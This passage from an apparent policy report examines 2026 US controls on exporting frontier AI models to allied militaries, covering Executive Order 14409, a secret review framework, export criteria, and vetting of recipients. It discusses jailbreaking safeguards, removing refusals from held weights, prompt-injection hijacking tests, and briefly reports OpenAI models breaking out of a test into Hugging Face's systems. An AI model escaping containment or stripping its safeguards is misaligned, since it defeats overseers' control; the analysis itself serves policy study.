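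By mid-July, case-by-case government approval had spread to the laboratories' own programmes. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Until then, the laboratories had made these decisions themselves, also without common rules. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes their standards for access as fragmented and ad hoc.

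### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

Meanwhile, officials were designing a formal process for reviewing new models. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. An earlier draft would have required a 90-day review before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. Trump rejected that draft on 21 May, saying it could weaken America's lead in AI.

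Under the final order, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer do the following:

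- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- select those partners together with the government.

The tests are about hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at spotting artillery in drone footage might not be covered. An exporting government would still have good reason to care which armies had it.

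The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's later actions "a stark contradiction" of this, which is hard to dispute as a matter of policy. The order and the June directive can still coexist legally, because the disclaimer limits only what that section authorises. Commerce relied on powers it claimed under a separate statute, and another section of the order does not change agencies' existing legal authority.

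Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. It included an instruction to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", meaning American ones (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). HSF Kramer interprets the June measures as a single policy under which the US government seeks unrestricted use of frontier models, including for warfare, while curtailing access for foreign governments and businesses.

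Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

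A few of the terms have appeared in the press. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that companies may submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms, and that released open models are exempt. Semafor expected the framework to follow the reviews officials were already carrying out.

Much of what a developer or customer would want to know remains secret or undecided. De Mooy's examples are which abilities make a model covered, when the 30 days begin, what happens if the government has not finished when they end, how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, and how a developer can challenge a decision. Some secrecy is sensible, since adversaries could learn from a full description of the tests which abilities the NSA worries about most. De Mooy accepts this and considers review before release reasonable in principle. But she says that governments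 have long published the thresholds in export rules, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping their methods of assessment classified, and she thinks the framework could work the same way.

The objections came from across the political spectrum. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, had said the June directive failed to adhere to the rule of law. The Center for American Progress warned that a president could use a secret process to reward friends and punish critics, though it conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

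By September a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that only big companies had read it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. A small American laboratory can at least ask to take part, but the order gives a foreign defence ministry no role.

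### Whether the framework bars sharing with allies

The order does not mention foreign governments, and nothing in it says that a trusted partner must be American. The framework may be stricter. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed this among the unanswered questions in mid-October, when the text was still secret. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

The best evidence is a White House request that became public in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico broke the story, relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A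 senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

The official's reason makes sense for a model that finds software flaws, because whoever has it first can repair their own systems before others find the same flaws. But Britain and other NATO members use much of the same software. During an American head start, their networks keep flaws that the United States already knows how to find, unless it shares the fixes.

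The request does not show what the framework contains. Officials may have been applying one of its clauses, or they may have needed a separate request because no clause applied. A voluntary framework cannot by itself forbid a company from sharing a model with Britain. A laboratory that ignored the request would have broken no published rule, but it would have risked angering an administration that had shut down two models in one evening.

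Anthropic appears to have complied. It said that its newest model, Mythos 5.1, was available only to a set of US organisations. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a fuller account of the Politico story on the Greek news site Enikos.gr, reports that the company also said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. That is compatible with the stated policy if American officials had tested Astra first.

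### What allies could get

The table shows what was open to allied governments, their armed forces included, from April to September.

| Period in 2026 | What allies could get | What they could not get |
|---|---|---|
| April to 11 June | Mythos, if Anthropic invited them into Glasswing; Fable 5 from 9 June | Mythos without an invitation |
| 12 to 25 June | Older Claude models and OpenAI's released models | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were also off for Americans |
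| 26 to 30 June | The same older models; GPT-5.6 only as a preview partner | Fable 5; Mythos 5, which returned only for approved organisations |
| July and August | Fable 5; GPT-5.6 after its broad launch; Mythos 5 as a Glasswing partner, reportedly with US approval | Mythos 5 without a place in Glasswing |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested before release | Mythos 5.1, which was limited to US organisations |

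The June directive made no exception for members of the G7, NATO or the Five Eyes. Trump met the other G7 leaders at Evian on 17 June, five days after the letter, and the controls stayed in place for all their countries for almost two more weeks. The September request concerned Britain, which belongs to all three groups.

Allies obtained some advanced models through individual arrangements. According to Axios, a European Commission spokesman said at the start of July that the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, and still hoped to get Mythos through Glasswing. OpenAI formed cyber partnerships with allied governments that same summer, and NATO gained access through Daybreak in November. If CNBC's report was right and the practice continued, Washington must have approved NATO as a partner, using criteria that nobody outside the process can check.

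Some critics think case-by-case approval harms the United States as well. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the June cut-off strengthened other countries' desire for their own AI, and reports that foreign diplomats were already frustrated with Glasswing before the cut-off. RANE warned that restrictions could shift foreign sales to Chinese competitors. In remarks quoted by Axios, Trump presented the difficulty as a result of success, saying that "we are leading everybody by a lot".

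CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports on a 3 December meeting between administration officials and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which had signed a White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These commitments cover how the companies control their own models and include no terms for foreign access.

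## Which models may be exported

In 2026 American officials stopped, cleared and delayed models without saying publicly what made a model too capable to export. A predictable rule would need a test that a laboratory could apply to its own model. The government could consider how much computation went into training, what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or whether the recipient could get a comparable model elsewhere.

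These tests can give very different results for models released in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol for general use and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is Sol with further training for security work. The Chinese company Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.2, so any army can download it.

### Training compute

The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A compute threshold is convenient because a laboratory knows roughly where a model will fall before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what the model can do. A government could check the laboratory's figure against records of chips and electricity, but outsiders mostly have to estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, lists no training compute for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5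 and labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5, both discussed below, "speculative".

The computation used to train a model can be a poor guide to its capability. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, about 5.8 × 10^24. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, were 147, 150 and 148, well within one another's margins of error. The threshold would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, and Kimi K2.5 did about as well as either with roughly one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's computation.

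The test cannot separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because they share the same weights. It would probably separate Sol from GPT-5.6-Cyber only if the extra training happened to push the second model over the threshold. GLM-5.2 probably falls far below the threshold, since Epoch AI puts GLM-4.7, an earlier model in the series, at 4.4 × 10^24.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) also objects to compute thresholds because a narrow model built for one military purpose may do that job better than a general model. This objection matters more for armies than for most customers. A small model that finds vehicles in drone footage would take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which models officials should test than which they should release.

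### Measured capability

A capability test gives the model tasks and counts how many it completes. The public evidence on cyber operations is fairly good. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw, and its score is the share of possible steps towards full control that it achieves. Mythos Preview (the predecessor of Mythos 5) scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

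On CAISI's other main benchmark, a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%. If a government barred exports of any model scoring above 50%, GPT-5.5 could be exported under the first benchmark but not under the second. Combining many benchmarks makes the result less arbitrary. Epoch AI aggregated about fifteen and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits. But someone still has to pick the benchmarks and the cut-off, and replace them as models improve.

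Outsiders have a hard time verifying the capability of closed models. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation. Anyone with enough hardware can test an open model, and the results can contradict its developer's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had kept private so that no developer could train on it.

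The official also has to decide whether to test the underlying model or the product with its safeguards. Anthropic reported that Fable 5, with its safeguards on, made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests. Anthropic also sells the underlying model under the name Mythos 5, and said at launch that it had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model in the world.

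#### Developers' own levels

Developers already rate how dangerous their models are, and a government could use those ratings to decide which models to export. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its internal Preparedness Framework, which includes the levels High and Critical for cybersecurity. In August OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Allies could use Astra the next month, so OpenAI evidently treats that level as a reason for more precautions rather than as a bar to foreign use.

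These levels are also coarse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) rates both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High, below Critical, but the company restricts one of them to a much smaller group of users. A company that grades its own product for export also has an obvious interest in a grade that allows the export. A government could use the levels safely only if it ran some of the tests itself.

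#### Biology, chemistry and military intelligence

Directly testing whether a model can help make biological or chemical weapons would require attempting dangerous work, so evaluators use harmless tasks that resemble it. Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect how the shell of a virus used in gene therapy assembles. Mythos-class models did this better than specialised protein models, without being explicitly trained for it. Anthropic pointed out that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The data came from a biotechnology company's unpublished work, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

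The result is evidence about only one step in making a weapon, which also requires many others, including laboratory work that a model cannot do by itself. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measures how often and in how much detail the model answers sensitive questions, but not whether the answers are right. A government that relied on such evidence might deny an allied army's vaccine researchers a model that gives detailed but wrong answers, or approve a more capable model because it answers less often or in less detail.

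Khlaaf and colleagues argue that attention to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has crowded out concern about existing military uses in intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. They propose keeping commercial models, and the personal data in them, out of military systems altogether, which would end most of the exports at issue here. One can reject that proposal and still accept the criticism, because officials who test only for hacking and weapons of mass destruction learn very little about what a model would add to an artillery brigade.

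### The strength of the safeguards

The government seems to have based its decisions to impose and later lift the June 2026 export controls on the strength of Fable 5's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards.

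A government could judge a model's safeguards by how much effort it takes to jailbreak them. Requiring safeguards that nobody can get around would not work. Anthropic wrote at the launch that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. The effort required depends heavily on who is trying. A public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, while AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. An army worried about foreign intelligence services should give more weight to AISI's result.

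Safeguards can also be too strict. Anthropic admits that Fable 5's classifiers catch harmless requests. It says they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, averaged over all users, but a military hospital or a network defence unit would trigger them far more often because its ordinary work falls in the blocked categories.

A model's refusals can also depend on how requests are worded. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. When CAISI gave the same model ten exploit-building tasks without the malicious framing, it refused none. A military user has no reason to state bad intentions, so a safeguard that depends on users stating them will do little to hold that user to the agreed purpose.

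### Export-grade versions

If safeguards can be adjusted, a government can let different customers have different versions of a model instead of simply exporting or withholding it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that this will become American practice, with partners receiving different levels of capability from the same underlying systems.

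Anthropic's product line already works this way, though the company did not design it around nationality. Mythos 5 lacks the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned a version for selected life scientists that would lack the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. These safeguards are separate from the weights, as Nachez notes in *Same model, different safeguards*. An exporter could therefore give one version to an ally's medical research institute and another to its cyber command without training a new model.

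OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has different weights because OpenAI trained it further, partly to make it refuse less.

OpenAI measured how often each version would respond to requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login:

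| Version | Share of advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, safeguards on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Most of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from differences in what the models agree to do. OpenAI describes the figures as measures of willingness, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* presented them as rates of success at hacking tasks. OpenAI's capability results support its description. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on one exploit benchmark, but Sol did better on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, and also at finding flaws and writing reports on them. The table also shows that removing the classifiers barely changed the result, so Sol's trained refusals accounted for nearly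 all the blocking of requests like these.

#### The comparison with weapons

Arms exporters have long sold reduced versions of their weapons. The United States, for example, has supplied Abrams tanks to foreign buyers without the depleted-uranium armour fitted to its own. The buyer of such a tank cannot restore the missing armour, but the buyer of an export-grade model might be able to restore a blocked ability, because it is still in the model's weights.

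A supplier can change a hosted model after delivery, which makes the export version safer for the exporter than a downgraded jet but less dependable for the buyer. Anthropic tells users when it switches them from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, but a supplier could technically switch models without notice. An air force might then notice the downgrade only when its results got worse.

An older or smaller model is the closest match to the downgraded tank. An ally that received Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos 5 would have a weaker model even if it removed the safeguards, though it could improve the model by fine-tuning if it held the weights. But the weaker model would be worse at everything, including tasks no exporter objects to, such as logistics and translation.

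#### Whether the lock holds

An export-grade version is useful only to the extent that the recipient cannot unlock it. Under hosted access, the supplier controls the classifiers, so it mainly has to notice attempts to trick them. Some attacks become visible only across many requests, which is partly why Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. A defence ministry that insists on no record of its prompts is asking the supplier to give up part of what keeps the export version restricted.

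The idea mostly fails if the recipient holds the weights. A ministry with Fable 5's weights could run the model without the classifiers and have something very close to Mythos 5 the same day. With Sol's weights, it would have Daybreak Blue immediately, but would have to train away the refusals to get near Daybreak Red. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes that step as often easy. A thief who copied the weights could do the same.

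OpenAI's rules for its security partners fit this reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), firms such as Accenture and CrowdStrike can use Daybreak models in their work for customers, but access to the models stays with the approved partner. An exporting government could license an export-grade version for hosted use based on its safeguards. For a disconnected installation or a transfer of weights, it should decide on the assumption that the recipient will have all of the underlying model's capabilities.

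### Foreign availability

The AI Diffusion Rule exempted closed models no more advanced than the best published one, which was a rough test of foreign availability. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warned in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* that if other capable countries do not restrict open weights too, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. Uren (2026) went further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that open models had already made the question of who should have Mythos irrelevant.

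Open models can do harm, but they can also help with defense. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

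Still, Uren's conclusion was premature. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports AISI and CAISI's tests of Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model announced three weeks after his article. Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged twenty. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The closed models had their system-level safeguards off, so the comparison is with something like Mythos 5, not the product an ordinary subscriber gets.

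Foreign availability is the easiest test for outsiders to check, but only for the open model, which anyone can download. The closed model must still be measured for comparison. The result also depends on which capabilities are compared. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber capability but only to the older GPT-5.2 overall. In June 2026, a rule based on cyber tests would have allowed the export of Opus 4.6, while a rule based on general capability would probably have blocked it. Either rule would have kept Mythos 5 restricted.

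Models with equal scores may also differ in ways that matter to an army. CAISI tried to hijack models by hiding instructions in the emails and documents they were processing. GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open models but easier than the American closed ones. A Polish staff officer may also hesitate to put a Chinese model on a classified network. If so, the Chinese model is not a usable substitute, and a US refusal to export an American one would still leave the Polish army worse off.

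### How much of the lag a licence review uses up

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. Under a foreign availability rule, a closed model would need a licence for export to a foreign military only until an open model matched it. An early licence would therefore be valuable to the recipient only during those months.

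We assume that the laboratory applies on the day it releases the model, that only the review delays delivery, and that the open equivalent arrives exactly four months (122 days) after the release. We also assume review times of 60 and 120 days, since no government has published one for this purpose. A 60-day review uses 49% of that period and leaves the recipient 62 days with a better model than it could download. A 120-day review uses 98% and leaves two days, so the ministry would gain almost nothing over waiting for the open model.

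The result depends strongly on the lag:

| Lag of open models | Days left after a 60-day review | Days left after a 120-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Epoch AI's estimate of October 2025) | 31 | None; the open model arrives 29 days earlier |
| 4 months (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 62 | 2 |
| 6 months | 123 | 63 |
| 7 months | 153 | 93 |

A laboratory can close the window sooner by releasing a successor. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and launched GPT-5.6 broadly on 8 July. A 120-day review of GPT-5.5 would have ended on 21 August, six weeks after that launch. Unless the licence covered later versions, the recipient would have been approved only for the older model.

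If officials wrongly approve a model that an open one will match in four months, the recipient gets those capabilities only four months early. A government confident in the four-month figure would therefore have reason to review quickly and accept some errors.

Estimates of how far open models trail are too uncertain to justify much confidence, especially for cyber models. In October Epoch AI found that open models trailed by six to seven months on cyber capability, longer than its general figure. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite pattern, with a lag of about four months in cyber and six overall. AISI found a lag of four months on narrow hacking tasks and up to seven on long simulated attacks, and put the gap through most of 2025 at six to ten months. The organisations used different tasks, and Epoch AI tested a later model, so the figures do not strictly contradict each other.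 But an official who needed one number for a regulation would have trouble defending any of them.

All these figures also measure how long ago closed models were as capable as open models are today. An export official needs a forecast of how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference with scores from a general capability index. GLM-5.2, at 51 points, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 already scored 60. When the best closed model has just improved sharply, open models may take much longer to match it than the last measured lag. AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the models for which governments are most likely to want to require a licence.

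For other military work, open models could lag closed ones by more or less time than in cyber, or could be ahead. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. A ministry that holds an open model's weights can fine-tune it on years of classified sonar recordings or drone footage that it would never send to a foreign server. The fine-tuned model might beat the newest closed model at that one task on the day the closed model is released.

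## Which militaries may receive a model

A government that considers a model safe to export still has to decide who may have it. Officials and companies usually answer with a list of trusted allies, but such a list doesn't show whether a particular unit or agency is an acceptable recipient, or whether its network is secure enough.

A buyer can be an ally and still use equipment that the exporter does not trust. Turkey joined NATO in 1952, and its pilots were already training on the American F-35 fighter when Washington removed the country from the programme in 2019. Turkey had bought a Russian air-defence system, and American officials feared that the system would collect data on the F-35. An exporter could refuse a defence ministry a frontier model for a similar reason if the ministry wanted to run it in a data centre that a hostile state's engineers maintain.

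### The state

When choosing recipients, exporters usually look first at treaty or intelligence ties. A mutual defence treaty shows that two states expect to fight on the same side. Years of intelligence sharing are better evidence for this choice, because the exporter has seen how the partner handles secrets. Neither predicts how an ally will use a model in a war that the exporter stays out of.

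A recipient's conduct in past wars and its human rights record help predict how it will use a model, though they matter more for some uses than for others. A model that summarises intercepted messages can help an army find enemy artillery, but it can just as easily help a security service find protest organisers. An account that can only check a navy's own software for flaws is much less useful to a repressive government.

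Exporters also worry about diversion, in which the model reaches someone they did not approve. The recipient government may share it with a third country as a matter of policy, an officer may lend out a login, or a foreign intelligence service may break in. Assessing the recipient state mainly helps exporters guard against deliberate sharing by its government.

Some exporters also ask what the recipient offers in return. An executive order of February 2026 directed American agencies transferring arms to favour partners that invest in their own defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026). A partner's contribution is a poor test of eligibility because it doesn't indicate the risk of misuse. It is more useful for deciding which eligible partner receives a model first, for example when computing power is scarce, as it reportedly was for Mythos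 in April.

American arms law has its own version of these criteria. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Foreign Military Sales (FMS) Program General Information*, a chapter of the Pentagon's manual for government-to-government sales, lists four conditions that come from the Arms Export Control Act and the Foreign Assistance Act:

1. The president must find that supplying the buyer will strengthen American security and promote world peace.
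2. The buyer must agree not to pass the item to anyone except its own officers, employees and agents, or use it for another purpose, without American consent.
3. The buyer must protect the item to substantially the same degree as the United States does.
4. The buyer must be "otherwise eligible".

The last condition includes many statutory bars. A state can lose eligibility over a military coup, support for terrorism, the use of child soldiers or unpaid debts to American citizens. Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee a sale. In a direct commercial sale of arms, the State Department decides whether to license the company. Its bureaus consider whether the transfer fits American foreign policy, and the department may check the end user first.

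The human rights conditions are fairly loose. Section 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act bars security assistance to governments with a consistent pattern of gross violations, except in extraordinary circumstances. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Sales and Human Rights* (2025) notes that neither of the two main statutes explicitly requires buyers to follow the laws of war. Current policy tells officials to weigh the risk of abuses, but it forbids a transfer outright only if the U.S. government actually knows, when it approves the sale, that the buyer will use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. A military with a bad record could therefore still be approved if officials don't know of any plans to commit these crimes.

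### The unit

A defence ministry may contain a hospital, a network-defence team and an interrogation unit. Approving the ministry as a whole approves all of them.

The Pentagon normally limits Foreign Military Sales to organisations under the control of a country's defence ministry, and any other recipient needs special approval. Cyber models have mostly gone to organisations outside defence ministries. Most of the European government bodies OpenAI has named as users are civilian agencies, and Ukraine's digital ministry would need special approval first under the Pentagon's rule.

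The Leahy laws forbid certain American assistance to a unit of a foreign security force when there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights. The State Department generally takes a gross violation to mean torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance or rape by officials who abuse their position. It vets units before they receive aid, and barring one unit does not disqualify the rest of the army.

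This approach suits a model quite well, because an exporter can refuse an interrogation unit and still supply a military hospital. But software moves between units more easily than equipment does. Congress has dealt with a similar problem in grant aid. When American officials cannot tell beforehand which unit will use the aid, the recipient government must agree not to give it to a barred unit. If the laboratory hosts the model itself, it could go further and issue accounts to named units, so that a unit without approval would have to borrow a login.

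AI companies already vet individual applicants, though for different risks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, US government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to a source quoted by Axios. OpenAI planned to vet Five Eyes members as well. A company can probably confirm that an applicant is a genuine network-defence team, but it is much less able to find out whether soldiers from the same brigade killed prisoners. An embassy and an intelligence service can investigate that kind of question.

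### The network

The security a recipient's network needs depends on how the recipient accesses the model. Under hosted access, the recipient never receives the weights, so the exporter mainly needs to know who can log in, whether the ministry closes accounts when officers leave, and whether an intruder already controls the users' computers. If the weights are stored on the recipient's premises, the exporter also needs to know who has administrator rights, who repairs the hardware, and what else connects to the system.

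US arms law requires a buyer to protect an item as the United States would, a condition that is hard to apply to AI models. American forces have settled rules for storing missiles, but the protection of a model varies with the laboratory and the customer. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so matching the American level of protection for that model would require no safeguards. An exporter would have to set a written standard, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for data centres that held controlled weights.

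Weak network security need not exclude an otherwise acceptable recipient. The exporter can offer hosted access instead of installing the model on the recipient's network, which protects the weights and still gives the recipient something useful. But good security does not make a unit with a record of torture a better recipient.

### Whether arms law reaches a subscription

None of these laws mentions AI subscriptions, and most probably do not cover them. The Arms Export Control Act covers defence articles and services. A general-purpose model is usually neither, so an allied army can open an account without a presidential finding and without making any promise to the US government about transferring the model to others.

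Section 502B is slightly wider. Its definition of security assistance includes licences to export defence articles, defence services and "600 series" items, which are military items that the Commerce Department controls, to foreign armed forces, police and intelligence services. This does not cover licences for general-purpose models, which are in none of these categories.

A ministry that bought a model with its own money would face no vetting under the Leahy laws, even if the government put the model on the Munitions List. The laws leave "assistance" undefined, and the executive branch takes it to mean support paid for with money that Congress appropriated. The Congressional Research Service explains that arms sales therefore fall outside the laws unless the buyer uses Foreign Military Financing, an American programme that helps allies pay for weapons.

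Oddly, an army would probably need unit vetting if American taxpayers funded its subscription, but it would not if it paid for the same subscription itself. A subsidy from a company would not trigger vetting either. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), for example, commits $1 billion of private money to subsidised access, training and support in the United States and abroad. However, an American firm that fine-tunes the model for targeting provides a defence service, so the State Department reviews the recipient as it would for a weapon.

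Exempting ordinary subscriptions from review is defensible. Foreign armies buy American word processors without a presidential finding, and few people would want to require one for a translation tool. The case for review is stronger when the model can build exploits or sort intelligence. A government could apply most arms-law conditions to such models, but it would have to extend unit vetting to cover sales as well as aid.

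### Meta's list

In 2024, Meta extended Llama to the Five Eyes governments and the private firms that work for them. It added further allies in 2025. Kaplan described the five countries added that year as "key democratic US allies", which suggests that Meta considered both alliance and form of government. He did not set out criteria, but said that Meta would consider further countries in consultation with the US government.

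The list named nine foreign states, all of them also favoured partners under the AI Diffusion Rule. It included NATO as an institution, but besides the United States it named only five of the alliance's 32 members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Italy). As written, the list let a Polish officer on a NATO staff use Llama for the alliance's work without giving the Polish army permission to use it.

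Kaplan wrote that countries are responsible for using AI ethically and lawfully, and pointed to a political declaration on military AI that the United States and many allies support. He set no conditions for particular units or networks. Since anyone can download Llama, the list matters mainly to organisations that follow licence terms, such as allied ministries and their contractors.

### OpenAI's military and civilian partners

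OpenAI announced its work with NATO alongside its work with several European governments, which makes the military part look larger than it is.

| Recipient | Type | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) | Alliance agency | Protecting NATO's networks, with up to 300 billion tokens a month |
| Participants in the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise | Multinational cyber exercise | Building and testing AI agents for cyber operations |
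| ENISA, the EU's cyber agency | Civilian | Found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use |
| CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team | Civilian | Helped find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers |
| National cyber agencies of France and Germany | Civilian | Defensive security work |
| Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation | Civilian | Protecting civilian infrastructure |

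NATO's token figure includes both input and output tokens, and it does not show which parts of NATO used the models. OpenAI says only that the NCIA gives access to NATO's "core institutions".

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from civilian use. ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents for the EU's institutions, used models from several companies to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. When recipients report such flaws, the fixes also protect American users of the same software.

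Crossed Swords, an exercise organised by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, a research and training body outside NATO's command structure, is the most clearly operational case. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents there with OpenAI's help. OpenAI says the training emphasised human oversight, but it describes the agents as tools for "cyber operations", a broader term than the "authorized security work" for which it offers Daybreak. An exercise is a fairly safe place to try this because it ends on a known date, but the participants still have their skills when they return home.

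An export approval for a whole defence ministry can let a model reach units that the exporter never considered. On 2 December 2026 the UK government announced that Arondite, a British defence company, would help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, including on the front line. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* mentions existing work with the Royal Navy's Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* reports that the £3.1 million project will let the ministry switch between suppliers' models without replacing the underlying systems. If one of those models were American, an approval that named only the Ministry of Defence would cover both an office in Whitehall and a commando patrol. The exporter would need to specify units and networks to treat them differently.

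### Pax Silica as a list of partners

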